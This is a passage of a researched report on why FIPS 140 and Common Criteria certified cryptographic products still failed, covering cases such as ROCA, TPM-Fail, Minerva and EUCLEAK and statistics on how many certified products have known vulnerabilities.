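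Fortinet released a patch in November 2016, a month after the researchers reported the problem. It had already dropped X9.31 from FortiOS 5 in 2012. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its policy but could not find the source code to confirm it, and the affected versions were already out of support. BeCrypt said its module used the fixed key only for self-tests and that version 3.0 no longer contained X9.31. ViaSat's US office had no record of its product. The remaining vendors sent no substantive reply.

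Green concluded that government certifications of cryptography are "largely worthless" if laboratories miss a weakness this old. A reader replied to his post that FIPS at least stops vendors from selling ciphers they invented themselves. That is true, but validation did little to protect FortiOS customers when the key was in a public document. Another commenter pointed out that the whole process assumes an honest vendor, but most of the 12 vendors seem to have been honest, and their products still passed.

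### Taiwan's identity cards

Taiwan's citizens use a government smart card to file taxes and deal with agencies online. Each card generates its own keys for RSA, an encryption and signature system. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Factoring the product is normally infeasible, but if two keys share a prime, anyone can find it by computing the greatest common divisor of the two products. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 (7 × 11) and 91 (7 × 13) is 7. A computer can do this calculation quickly even for numbers with 300 digits.

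In March 2012, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded the public keys from the government's directory (*Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, 2013). They broke 103 of the roughly two million 1024-bit keys with a 45-minute search for common divisors. The search worked because the cards had produced some primes more than once, which should never happen.

The shared primes showed how the cards had failed. One of them appeared in 46 keys, and in binary it is two ones followed almost entirely by zeros. The chip had evidently supplied only zeros. The card had then set the top two bits to one, as it did for every prime, and searched upwards for the next prime number. Other primes repeated a short pattern, such as 001, from end to end. The researchers generated all the primes these patterns could produce, then used a more advanced method to find primes that differed from a pattern in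 a few places. This raised the total to 184 keys, including many that shared no prime with any other.

The chip, from Renesas, had a German Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, and the card, from Chunghwa Telecom, had a FIPS 140-2 validation at level 2. In FIPS mode, the card's software checked the chip's noise source for obvious failures and passed its output through a pseudorandom generator. In its other mode, the software did neither and made keys from the raw output.

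According to the researchers' website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the vendor disclosed the second mode during the validation. The only consequence was a note on the certificate limiting it to cards "operated in FIPS mode". Taiwan's certificate authority estimates that it issued about 10,000 cards in the other mode through "human error". The Common Criteria certification report similarly stated that the developer of the card's software "shall" process the chip's random numbers further, but the chip kept its certificate whether or not the developer did so.

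FIPS mode might not have caught every bad key either. The chip produced 16 bits at a time, so a repeating 001 pattern gives 0010010010010010 and then 0100100100100100. These blocks differ, so they pass the FIPS 140-2 check for repeated output. A test for short repeating patterns would have caught the fault easily, but only on a chip that was failing at the time. The website's account suggests that laboratories tested a few chips under a limited range of conditions. It reports finding no evidence that anyone had assessed the design of the noise source.

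When the researchers reported the first 103 keys in April 2012, the authority replaced only those cards, leaving the other weak keys in use, including those the researchers broke later. After receiving the longer list in June 2013, the authority confirmed the results and began contacting 408 registration offices to trace and replace every vulnerable card from the batch.

### USB drives with one unlocking message

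In late 2009, the German security company SySS found that it could open several encrypted USB drives without the password. The drives encrypted data with AES, and their owners unlocked them by typing a password into a Windows program. In *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, Schneier quotes an account of the flaw. Once the program had accepted a password, it sent the drive a string of characters that was the same for every password and every drive of that type. SySS wrote a small tool that altered the program in the computer's memory so that it sent the string whatever the user typed.

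The affected models came from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim, and at least three of them had FIPS 140-2 validations. In its first analysis, reported in Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), NIST attributed the flaw to the software that authorised decryption, not to the validated module. Some validations of such drives explicitly exclude the software. NIST's *Certificate #1442*, for example, covers an Imation drive but excludes the files supplied on its built-in CD partition.

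NIST's distinction follows the rules about module boundaries, but the drives' design was still partly at fault. The drives unlocked for anyone who sent the right string, whereas a drive that checked the password itself would have stayed locked however much someone altered the program on the PC. Level 2 requires a login, but it is hard to see what that achieved if the drive could not distinguish a correct password from a wrong one.

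SanDisk's drive also had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL2+, issued in September 2009, only months before SySS's discovery became public. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) states that the PC sends the password to the drive, and the drive's own software compares it with a stored one. But according to the public vulnerability entry, reproduced in Vulners' *PRION:CVE 2010 0224*, a program on the PC checked the password.

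The evaluators might have noticed the contradiction if they had tested the login directly. SanDisk had no public development kit for this model, so they tried to send commands to the drive with an older kit. The hardware differed, and they "were unable to exercise login and logout related functions" this way. They noted the gap in the public report, and the drive still passed. They could also have captured and compared the messages the PC program sent to the drive for two different passwords.

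Kingston recalled its affected drives, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*. Verbatim said the problem affected only the PC application, not the hardware. Trek Technology made the same mistake. In *Programmed Insecurity*, Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber (2011) of SySS describe a Trek drive that sent its stored password to the PC for comparison. The drive disguised part of the password with a one-byte key, which it also sent.

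### A self-test that weakened the YubiKey

The YubiKey is a small USB device for logging in and signing documents. Its maker, Yubico, sells a separate FIPS series to government customers. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) disclosed a flaw that affected only this series, in two firmware versions. The self-tests that FIPS 140-2 requires at startup left predictable data in the buffer where the device kept its random numbers, and the first operations after each start used that data.

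Up to 80 bits could be predictable. This made little practical difference to an RSA key of 2,048 bits or more, but it was much more serious for ECDSA, a signature algorithm that uses a secret nonce. With up to 80 of the nonce's 256 bits fixed, an attacker who collected several signatures could calculate the private key. For website logins, the attacker would also have needed to get past the connection's encryption and know the user's password.

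The standard did not allow a module to use test data as random numbers, and the validation for both versions was later revoked. But neither the vendor's documents nor a known-answer test would have revealed the error. A reviewer could have found it by following the buffer through the source code, or by restarting the device repeatedly and comparing the first random values, which would have been partly the same each time. Tests on a long run of output would probably have missed it, because the buffer filled with proper random data once the device had used up the leftover test data.

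Yubico found the problem itself in March 2019, had corrected firmware ready by the end of April and offered to replace customers' keys. It saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A check that FIPS 140-2 required had led to the error, as with OpenSSL's broken Dual_EC code. Ordinary YubiKeys, without the FIPS label, were not affected.

### Side channels in CTR_DRBG

CTR_DRBG is one of the three generators that remained in SP 800-90 after NIST withdrew Dual_EC. It encrypts a counter that goes up by one for each block, and it replaces its key after every request. Cohney, Kwong and colleagues found in *Pseudorandom Black Swans* that 68% of the implementations in the CMVP's database supported it. Replacing the key avoids the weakness of X9.31, but only if nobody can learn the current key while the generator is working.

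Several implementations of CTR_DRBG leaked the key through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same computer share. Software often speeds up AES by looking up precomputed values in tables, and the entries it reads depend on the key. Another program on the machine can time its own memory accesses to infer which entries were read, and then work out the key. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks on AES for more than a decade, and most libraries had switched to the processor's safer built-in AES instructions for ordinary encryption. But some still used the tables inside CTR_DRBG, including the FIPS module of OpenSSL 1.0.2, the NetBSD operating system and FortiOS 5, the version in which Fortinet had replaced X9.31.

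The researchers demonstrated the attack on a program that connected to a malicious web server while spy software ran on the same computer. The server got the program to reveal about 2,000 bytes of the generator's output. With these bytes and the cache timings, the researchers recovered the generator's state. The implementations then added too little fresh randomness to make the next outputs unpredictable, so the researchers could work out the nonce of the program's next signature. The nonce gave them the program's long-term private key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the program in later connections.

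In a second experiment they attacked software inside Intel SGX, a protected area of the processor meant to keep programs safe even from the operating system. This attack required observing only three AES encryptions and none of the generator's output.

The tables were visible in the source code, which is public for OpenSSL and NetBSD. But SP 800-90A, the part of the standard that defines the generator, does not cover side channels, and an implementation that leaks its key can still pass the algorithm tests. The design of OpenSSL's module mattered more than most because other vendors could build the module into their products and rely on its validation instead of paying for their own.

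NetBSD and Fortinet issued fixes after the researchers contacted them in May 2019. OpenSSL replied that such attacks were outside its threat model, the set of attackers it tries to defend against. That position is reasonable for a computer that runs only trusted software, but less so for a cloud server that runs several customers' programs at once.

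## How did flawed security chips pass high-assurance evaluation?

Flawed chips passed mainly because the laboratories tested them against known kinds of attack, and later evaluations reused the results. A security chip is a small processor, used in passports, bank cards and login tokens, that should keep its keys secret even from someone who holds it. For the higher grades, a laboratory reads the chip's source code, measures its power use and electromagnetic emissions, and tries to extract keys. Laboratories therefore examined these chips much more rigorously than most of the FIPS 140 modules with fixed keys. Independent researchers still broke them, in one case with equipment costing about €10,000.

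| Attack | Certified product | Level held | What gave the key away | What an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips with its RSA library | EAL5+ or higher, AVA_VAN.5 | Primes with a hidden structure | The public key and computing time |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | STMicroelectronics ST33 chip | EAL4+ | Time taken to sign | Fewer than 40,000 timed signatures |
| Minerva (2019) | Athena IDProtect card | EAL4+ | Time taken to sign | About 2,100 timed signatures |
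| Titan (2021) | NXP P5x chips | EAL5+, AVA_VAN.5 | Electromagnetic emissions | About 10 hours with the device |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon chips | Up to EAL6+, AVA_VAN.5 (AVA_VAN.4 for some) | Electromagnetic emissions | A few minutes of recording |

### ROCA: primes with a pattern

To find each of the two primes in an RSA key, software usually picks a random number, tests whether it is prime, and tries again if it isn't. This is slow on a small chip, because most candidates turn out to be divisible by 3, 5, 7 or another small prime. Infineon's library avoided those candidates by building every prime in the form

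p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first few dozen primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. The library chose only k and a at random. No power of 65537 is divisible by any of the primes that make up M, so p isn't divisible by them either.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues worked out this formula from keys the chips had produced, without seeing the code. They published it in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), which gave ROCA its name. Each prime in a 2,048-bit key is 1,024 bits long, but the shortcut left it with only about 308 bits of randomness, about 53 from *k* and 255 from *a*.

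A toy version uses M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, so every generated prime has the form 210k + (17ᵃ mod 210). With k = 1 and a = 1, the prime is 210 + 17 = 227. With k = 2 and a = 3, it is 420 + 83 = 503. The public key contains their product, 114,181, which leaves 151 when divided by 210, the same remainder as 17⁴. Powers of 17 leave only 12 different remainders, whereas the product of two ordinary primes could leave any of 48.

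Real keys from Infineon's library are recognisable for the same reason. Dividing the public number of one of these keys by 37 always leaves a remainder of 1, 10 or 26, while an ordinary key could leave any of 36 remainders. Repeating the check with the other primes in M identifies the library almost with certainty, in a fraction of a second.

The structure also helps an attacker factor the key. In 1996 the mathematician Don Coppersmith had shown how to factor an RSA number quickly given about half the bits of one prime. An attacker who guesses the correct value of a knows the remainder of p modulo M, which is more information than Coppersmith's method needs. There are far too many values of a to try, so the researchers replaced M with a smaller divisor of M, chosen so that the powers of 65537 leave far fewer remainders. Each remainder reveals less about p, but still enough for the method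 to work. For a 2,048-bit key, this reduced the search to about 2^34 guesses.

| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Estimated cost of rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40–80 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $20,000–40,000 |
| 3,072 bits | About 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | About a billion years | Out of reach |

The guesses are independent, so a thousand cores could break a 2,048-bit key in under two months. 3,072-bit keys resist the attack better than 4,096-bit ones. The library used the same M for 2,048-bit and 3,072-bit keys, so the remainder reveals a smaller share of each prime in a 3,072-bit key.

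Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with affected 2,048-bit keys. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts and vote online, and an attacker who factored a key could have signed in its owner's name. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the government learned of the problem at the beginning of September 2017, shortly before municipal elections. In early November it suspended the cards' digital certificates, which tie a key to a person, until holders had updated to elliptic-curve keys. Factoring a card's key cost up to $40,000, so large-scale forgery was unlikely, but forging a signature on a single valuable contract might have been worth the price.

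### How a leaked nonce gives away the private key

The other four attacks target ECDSA, the signature algorithm with a secret nonce. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer picks a fresh nonce k, derives r from it, and computes

s = (h + r × d) / k

where h is a digest of the message and d is the private key. All the arithmetic is modulo a large public number N, and dividing by k means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, rearranges the formula to show what happens if k gets out:

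d = (k × s − h) / r

An attacker can read r and s from the signature and compute h from the message, so one known nonce is enough to reveal the key.

Suppose N is 23, the private key d is 7, the nonce is 5, h is 10 and r is 9. Then h + r × d = 73, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which leaves 1. Multiplying 14 by 4 gives 56, which leaves 10, so s is 10. An attacker who learns the nonce computes 5 × s − h = 40, which leaves 17. Multiplying 17 by 18, the inverse of r, gives 306, which leaves 7, the private key.

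An attacker can also recover d from partial knowledge of several nonces. Each signature links d to its nonce, so any guess at d implies a value for every nonce. If the attacker knows that one nonce begins with eight zero bits, only about one guess in 256 remains possible. About 32 such signatures therefore contain enough information to identify a 256-bit key. Lattice reduction finds the key without trying every guess, which would be infeasible. Howgrave-Graham and Smart published this approach in 2001, well before the evaluation of any chip in the table.

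### Keys from a stopwatch: TPM-Fail and Minerva

In TPM-Fail and Minerva, signing was slightly faster when the nonce began with zeros, because the code skipped them. An attacker could time thousands of signatures, keep the fastest and apply lattice reduction.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that stores a computer's keys and helps check that nobody has tampered with its startup software. In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues tested several TPMs and recovered a key from STMicroelectronics' ST33 chip after fewer than 40,000 signatures. The chip held a French Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS 140-2 validation. Recovering a key from Intel's TPM, which is software running on a separate processor, took only about 1,300 signatures. The researchers also recovered a key that a VPN server kept in an Intel TPM, by timing 45,000 connections from another machine over a network.

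In *Minerva* (2020), Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues reported the same kind of leak in the Athena IDProtect smart card and in five software libraries. Their attack on the card, which also held both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates, needed 2,100 signatures. The card's public documents show that it ran on an Atmel chip with a separately certified cryptographic library, which offered both "secure" and "fast" elliptic-curve functions. The security target included a warning that the fast functions had no protection against power analysis. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the card's developers probably called the fast functions by mistake. If so, the evaluation of Atmel's library was sound on this point, and the laboratory that tested the finished card should have noticed which functions the card used.

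### Titan and EUCLEAK

The Titan and EUCLEAK attacks require physical access to the device and a probe held just above the chip. NinjaLab, a small company in Montpellier, carried out both attacks on login tokens, which prove a user's identity to a website by signing a challenge. An attacker who extracts the signing key has a working copy of the token for that site.

Google's Titan Security Key contained an NXP chip from the P5x family. Researchers can't load a key they have chosen onto such a token, so they can't compare its emissions with known secrets. NinjaLab therefore searched public certification reports for smart cards with similar NXP chips, bought one that it could program, and practised on it. The finished attack took about 10 hours with the token and 6 hours of computing.

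For EUCLEAK, Roche used the same approach on the YubiKey 5, whose chip comes from Infineon's SLE78 family. He practised on a programmable smart card from Feitian. After failing to find a weakness in the longest part of the signature computation, he noticed that a step near the end, which computes the inverse of the nonce, varied in duration.

Infineon's chips find the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions. With a nonce of 5 and N = 23, the algorithm divides 23 by 5, then 5 by the remainder 3, then 3 by 2, and finally 2 by 1. The quotients are 4, 1, 1 and 2. Anyone who knows these can run the chain backwards from 0 and 1:

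- 2 × 1 + 0 = 2
- 1 × 2 + 1 = 3
- 1 × 3 + 2 = 5, the nonce
- 4 × 5 + 3 = 23

On Infineon's chips, the time each division takes depends on the numbers involved, so the recording contains partial information about every quotient. Because N is public, Roche needed this information only for the first half of the chain and could compute what was missing.

As a defence, Infineon's chip multiplied the nonce by a random 32-bit mask before inverting it, so the recording revealed only their product. But a 32-bit mask has about four billion possible values, and a computer can find the right one in seconds.

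On a YubiKey 5Ci, Roche recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes. He selected the six recordings that were easiest to read and recovered the key from five of them. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly spent matching patterns by eye, and he thinks software could do it in under an hour. An attacker would also have to open the token's case and close it again without the owner noticing, which Roche didn't attempt. In many cases the attacker would need the owner's password too. Roche advises people to keep using the affected tokens because they still stop phishing, which is their main purpose.

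### Did 80 evaluations miss the flaw over 14 years?

Roche reports that the EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. The total is about right, but some of those evaluations were at a lower level. His overview diagram shows a total of 77 certificates, while his detailed tables show 83. Of those 83, one lists no cryptographic library, and another, issued while Infineon was preparing its fix, leaves out all the libraries. The remaining 81 or so could have covered the flawed code, but 28 of them were for TPMs, which Infineon had certified at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4, one grade below the top.

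The 83 certificates belong to 35 numbered series, so at least 48 of them renewed an earlier certificate. Roche writes that a single laboratory, TÜViT, did all the work, but the database entry in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists Deutsche Telekom Security as the laboratory for one of the chips, so at least two laboratories missed the flaw.

The 14-year figure starts from the chip family's first certificates, in 2010, and assumes that the library already had the flaw then. Roche didn't test a version that old. Feitian's card probably contained version 1.02.013, which first appears in certificates from 2012, so there is good evidence for 12 years and the other two are inferred. Roche extracted keys from the Feitian card and the YubiKey, confirmed the same leak on a newer Infineon chip called the Optiga Trust M, and saw only a similar pattern on a TPM. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied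 that all its chips were vulnerable.

Two chip certificates from 2012 are on Roche's list and also covered the RSA library behind ROCA, so their evaluations missed both flaws.

### Patches and new certificates up to 2026

By July 2024, three months after Roche reported the flaw, Infineon had a working patch that made the mask as long as the nonce. The company offered Roche a patched chip to test. He declined because he couldn't have confirmed the change without the source code, and left the check to the evaluation laboratories.

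Yubico had already been replacing Infineon's library with its own, and released the new version, firmware 5.7, in May 2024. YubiKeys can't take firmware updates, so the ones already sold stay vulnerable. GCVE's public vulnerability entry, *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), also lists Yubico's key-storage device for servers, the YubiHSM 2, with firmware before 2.4.0. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) names another affected token, the iShield Key 1. The German consultancy Secorvo (2024) noted that most makers of potentially affected products had not commented by autumn 2024.

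Infineon's TPMs were the first to be re-certified. BSI, the German federal office that runs the country's scheme, issued three certificates for patched firmware in October 2024. According to the certification report for one of them (BSI, 2024), the same laboratory, TÜViT, did the evaluation, reusing specific earlier results, and the grade remained AVA_VAN.4. Buyers would have had trouble learning why the new certificates were issued. For example, the sec-certs database entry for another of the three describes the new firmware as "including optimizations and bugfixes".

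Later certificates are harder to interpret. BSI (2025) recertified four TPM firmware versions that Roche lists as affected. It gave them the same grade but didn't use the standard protection profile for TPMs, which would let Infineon set its own claims for the old firmware. BSI (2026) certified newer TPM firmware with the profile.

BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) covers one of the affected smart-card chip models at AVA_VAN.5. It includes a new version of the elliptic-curve library, 3.05.002, and two older ones from Roche's list. According to the report, no attack at the "high" level succeeded. The manuals for all three versions date from November 2025, so the result may depend partly on precautions that card makers have to take. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which version a card contains.

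BSI told heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that German identity cards and passports were not vulnerable. Some contain the same chips, but none uses Infineon's library with them.

### Composite evaluation and the search for affected cards

A finished smart card usually contains a chip from one company and software from another. Under composite evaluation, the chip gets its certificate first. A laboratory, often a different one, then evaluates the card without repeating the work on the chip. It relies on a special report from the chip's laboratory, which explains what the card's evaluators have to take into account. The German and Dutch schemes require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months.

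Building on a component that is already certified saves much duplicated work, but a flaw in one chip can invalidate the assumptions behind many other certificates. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that 1,080 certified smart-card products, or 62% of the total, relied on another certified component in November 2023. It also identified about a dozen components that at least a tenth of all certified products depended on.

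Tracing those dependencies after ROCA was difficult because the official list doesn't record them. In June 2017, an affected Austrian company warned other EU countries through official channels, naming two smart-card products and their supplier but not Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues later tested whether Estonia could have worked out from this warning that its own cards were at risk. Their program looked up the certificates of the two products and followed the references to two Infineon chip certificates from 2012. More than a hundred other certificates referred to those chips, but the certificate for Estonia's card did not, because the card used a different certified chip with the same RSA library. To find it, someone had to realise that the library was the common factor and search again, starting from every chip that contained version 1.02.013.

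Public information was incomplete even after the researchers announced ROCA. The entry in the US vulnerability database named the library version but listed only TPMs, although most of Infineon's smart-card chips used it too. Searching the official Common Criteria site for the library's name found 3 certificates, and searching for its version number found 32. The researchers' program linked 16 certificates directly to the vulnerability and found another 119 that referred to those 16. The products with those 119 certificates still need to be checked, because a reference doesn't prove that a product uses the faulty function.

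The program also extended the lists for the other attacks. For TPM-Fail, it found six certificates with matching firmware, while the original paper had named only one. For Minerva, it found 32 certificates that referred directly to the vulnerable Atmel library.

### Should the laboratories have found these flaws?

Secrecy explains part of the failure. Infineon kept its prime-generation method confidential, so academic cryptographers could not review it as they would a published standard. But Nemec and colleagues reconstructed the method without access to the code, which the evaluation laboratory could request. Infineon replied in 2017 that the method dated back to 2000, that it had come into use about ten years later after thorough reviews, and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. This is a poor defence of the reviews, because evaluators who had the formula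 could have counted the random bits in each prime and seen that most were missing, and Coppersmith's method had been public since 1996. The full attack took original research, but such a large shortage of randomness was enough reason to reject the design.

The rules may have discouraged anyone from counting the primes a chip could generate. BSI still states in its 2026 report that the evaluation did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The laboratory does test whether the chip leaks keys while it runs an algorithm. A secret method of choosing primes could easily go unexamined, because no standards body had approved it and the laboratory's task was to look for leaks.

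The laboratories have less excuse for missing TPM-Fail and Minerva. Brumley and Tuveri published an attack on the same kind of timing leak in OpenSSL in 2011, and STMicroelectronics' chip got its certificate in 2018. A laboratory can find the leak just by timing many signatures made with known nonces and checking whether those with shorter nonces took less time.

EUCLEAK was much harder to find. Evaluators of smart-card chips work from a confidential catalogue of attack methods, and nobody had published a side-channel attack on this form of the Euclidean algorithm. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that describes the algorithm as safe for that reason. His own project spanned two years, and he gave it up at one point. More than six months of expert work already earns 25 points on the general scoring table for attack potential, one more than AVA_VAN.5 covers, though smart cards have their own version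 of the table.

But Roche spent much of that time reconstructing code that the evaluators could read. They could also load known keys into the chip. His early recordings showed that an operation on a secret number took a varying amount of time, which was a warning sign. Similar attacks on the binary Euclidean algorithm, a close relative of the one in the chip, had appeared by 2017. It seems fair to excuse the laboratory that examined the library in 2010, but harder to excuse the evaluations after 2017.

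By then, reuse made the flaw less likely to be found. When a chip is re-certified, evaluators concentrate on what has changed and on newly published attacks. The inversion code had apparently not changed, and no published attack applied to it, so they had little reason to re-examine code that had already passed. Infineon carried the code into three newer chip families, and the 32-bit mask defence probably made it look safe each time.

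## How often are certified products vulnerable, and do higher levels help?

The sec-certs study by Janovsky and colleagues found that about 7% of Common Criteria certificates cover a product with a publicly recorded vulnerability. The true share is probably much higher. The study also found that products evaluated at higher assurance levels tend to have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, but almost as many of them. Cases such as ROCA and ScreenOS don't show how common vulnerabilities are, because researchers rarely publish papers about products they failed to break.

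### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

The study relied on the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of security flaws. Each entry links to records that give the vendor, name and version of the affected products. Common Criteria certificates don't refer to these records, so the researchers wrote a program to match the two.

For each certificate, the program selects records from the same vendor whose version number fits the one in the certificate's title. It skips product names shorter than four characters because they would match almost anything. It compares the names by counting the characters it would have to add or delete to turn one into the other, ignoring word order. If the names are similar enough, the program assigns the certificate every vulnerability listed for that record.

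Two of the researchers independently checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates. They judged 89% of the matches correct, and 81 of the certificates had no wrong matches. A stricter program would have made fewer wrong matches but missed more correct ones.

| Certificates | Total | With a known vulnerability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,631 | 88 | 5.4% |
| Archived | 3,725 | 274 | 7.4% |
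| All | 5,356 | 362 | 6.8% |
| Only those matched to a product record | 684 | 362 | 53% |

The 6.8% figure includes the other 4,672 certificates as if their products had no flaws, although the program had no record to look up for them. The 53% figure excludes those certificates, but it is too high for a typical certified product because a product often gets a record only after someone reports a flaw in it. The share of certified products with a publicly known vulnerability probably lies between the two figures.

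Smart cards account for much of the gap. The program found only two vulnerabilities in them, ROCA in 16 certificates and Titan in 7, together about 1% of certified smart cards. Roche's list for EUCLEAK alone has 83 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the smart-card industry doesn't use the database as its main channel for reporting flaws, and they left smart cards out of the rest of their analysis. Removing smart cards from the total would raise the 6.8% to roughly 10%.

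Other errors inflate the count. About one match in nine is wrong, and the program counts a flaw anywhere in a product, even in a part the evaluators never examined. For example, a network camera was certified in Norway on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network, but a flaw in its network interface would still count. Janovsky and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that buyers generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product. That makes sense for estimating a buyer's risk, but it is a less fair test of the laboratories.

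About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate, even though evaluators at every level have to search public sources. The vendor may have patched some of these flaws in the certified version, and others may have been outside the evaluated part. Readers often can't tell which from the public documents, so the 41% doesn't measure how many flaws evaluators missed. The other 59% became public after certification, so evaluators could not have found them by searching public sources.

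### An earlier study and the current data

An earlier study by researchers at SAP and the French institute EURECOM, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, found much higher rates for operating systems and databases certified at EAL4+. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier looked up the products by hand and separated out those "under maintenance", whose vendors have later changes assessed without repeating the whole evaluation.

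| Products at EAL4+ | Share with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Operating systems under maintenance | 22% |
| Databases under maintenance | 25% |
| Databases not under maintenance | 85% |

These rates are higher partly because operating systems and databases are widely used and researchers report many flaws in them. The gap between 25% and 85% doesn't show that maintenance makes a database safer, because the two groups may differ in age or popularity. The groups were also probably small, since one of the study's charts shows just 13 databases certified at around this level. Kaluvuri and colleagues don't claim that the flaws affected the certified configurations.

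More recent data on vulnerability rates is scarce. In September 2026 the sec-certs database listed 6,995 Common Criteria records, about 1,600 more than the study covered. The project still links certificates to public vulnerability records, according to its *Vulnerability information* page, but its *Research* page lists no later paper that updates the count of vulnerable certificates. The newest paper listed, from 2025, examines how almost six thousand certificates refer to each other. Smart cards and other chips still make up 32.8% of certificates in sec-certs' June 2026 statistics, so a new count by the same method would again miss most flaws in those products.

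### The same mistakes as other software

The products covered by the 362 certificates in the main study had 3,114 vulnerabilities, mostly ordinary programming errors. The most common type, with 892 cases, was the buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Failure to check input properly (487) and exposure of sensitive information (349) were the next most common. The vulnerabilities also included cross-site scripting, a common flaw in web pages.

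Janovsky and colleagues compared their list of common flaws in certified products with a ranking of flaws in open-source projects by Bhandari and colleagues. The eight most common types in open-source software were all among the top 15 in certified products, so evaluation doesn't seem to eliminate any of the usual kinds of mistake. The comparison doesn't measure how many flaws there are in a given amount of code, so evaluation might still make them rarer.

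### What the correlations with assurance levels show

To test whether higher levels help, the researchers calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two scales rank the same products. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if four products at EAL1, EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4 have flaws with severity scores of 9, 7, 8 and 5, the correlation is −0.8 because severity mostly falls as the level rises.

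The real correlations are much weaker. The study measured severity by averaging the database's standard 0-to-10 scores for each product's flaws. The project's published code, sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis*, shows that the calculation excluded smart cards and counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
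|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Version control | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Interface specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Procedures for handling reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Squaring −0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in EAL account for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity ranking. Only products with at least one flaw have an average severity, which makes the sample considerably smaller. Judging by the published significance levels, the severity correlations use only about 200 certificates.

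The near-zero correlation between EAL and the number of flaws is weak evidence that levels make no difference. It covers 2,927 certificates, far more than the 684 that matched a product record. Most of the 2,927 must have counted as having no flaws because the program found no record for them, and those zeros would hide a real effect.

Oddly, the last row of the table shows that products whose vendors met stricter requirements for handling flaw reports had slightly more recorded flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested only for negative correlations and report finding no positive ones, but this +0.06 would have met their threshold for significance if they had tested for positive correlations too. The likely explanation is that vendors with good procedures for handling reports publish more of their flaws. A low count can therefore come from a vendor that discloses little as easily as from a secure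 product.

### Why higher levels might not be the cause

The type of product could explain much of the link between EAL and severity. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it over a network, and network equipment is often listed at a low level. For instance, sec-certs lists the 2026 US certificate for a Juniper switch as EAL1, even though the US scheme no longer uses the levels. Products at the top of the scale, such as data diodes, tend to have few functions and give an attacker few ways in. Comparing these groups would produce a negative correlation between EAL and severity even if the extra evaluation achieved nothing.

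A company that can afford a demanding evaluation may also employ better programmers and run its own security tests, which could make higher levels look more effective than they are. But researchers spend more time on widely used products and find more flaws in them. If popular operating systems tend to have higher-level certificates, that attention could hide a real benefit of the higher levels.

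The effects of individual requirements are also hard to separate. Version control has about the same correlation with severity as vulnerability analysis, although keeping track of versions doesn't find dangerous flaws. A higher EAL raises most of the requirements together, so the data can't show which of them helped, if any did. A fairer analysis would compare products of the same type, from the same years and with similar numbers of users.

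Flaws in the chips with the highest assurance levels can also do the most damage. In slides from March 2026, Vashek Matyas and Petr Svenda of the sec-certs team report that certified components used in more products tend to have higher assurance levels. The ten most widely used components are inside 16% of all active certified smart cards. A flaw in the cryptography of such a component would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on it. A high level may make a flaw less likely in any one chip, but a rate that counts each flaw once would understate the damage.

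### Flaws that laboratories catch before certification

Certification might do the most good through the flaws that vendors fix during an evaluation, but vulnerability databases don't record those. NIST has occasionally published figures from the laboratories for FIPS 140. In 2002 Annabelle Lee, who ran the CMVP, presented a survey of products submitted for validation, which Route Fifty reported in *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). The later figures come from NIST's annual computer security reports for 2011 and 2013.

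| Year | Modules with security flaws | Algorithm implementations with security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 80 of 164 (49%) | 88 of 332 (27%) |
| 2011 | 61% | 8% |
| 2013 | 35% | 7% |

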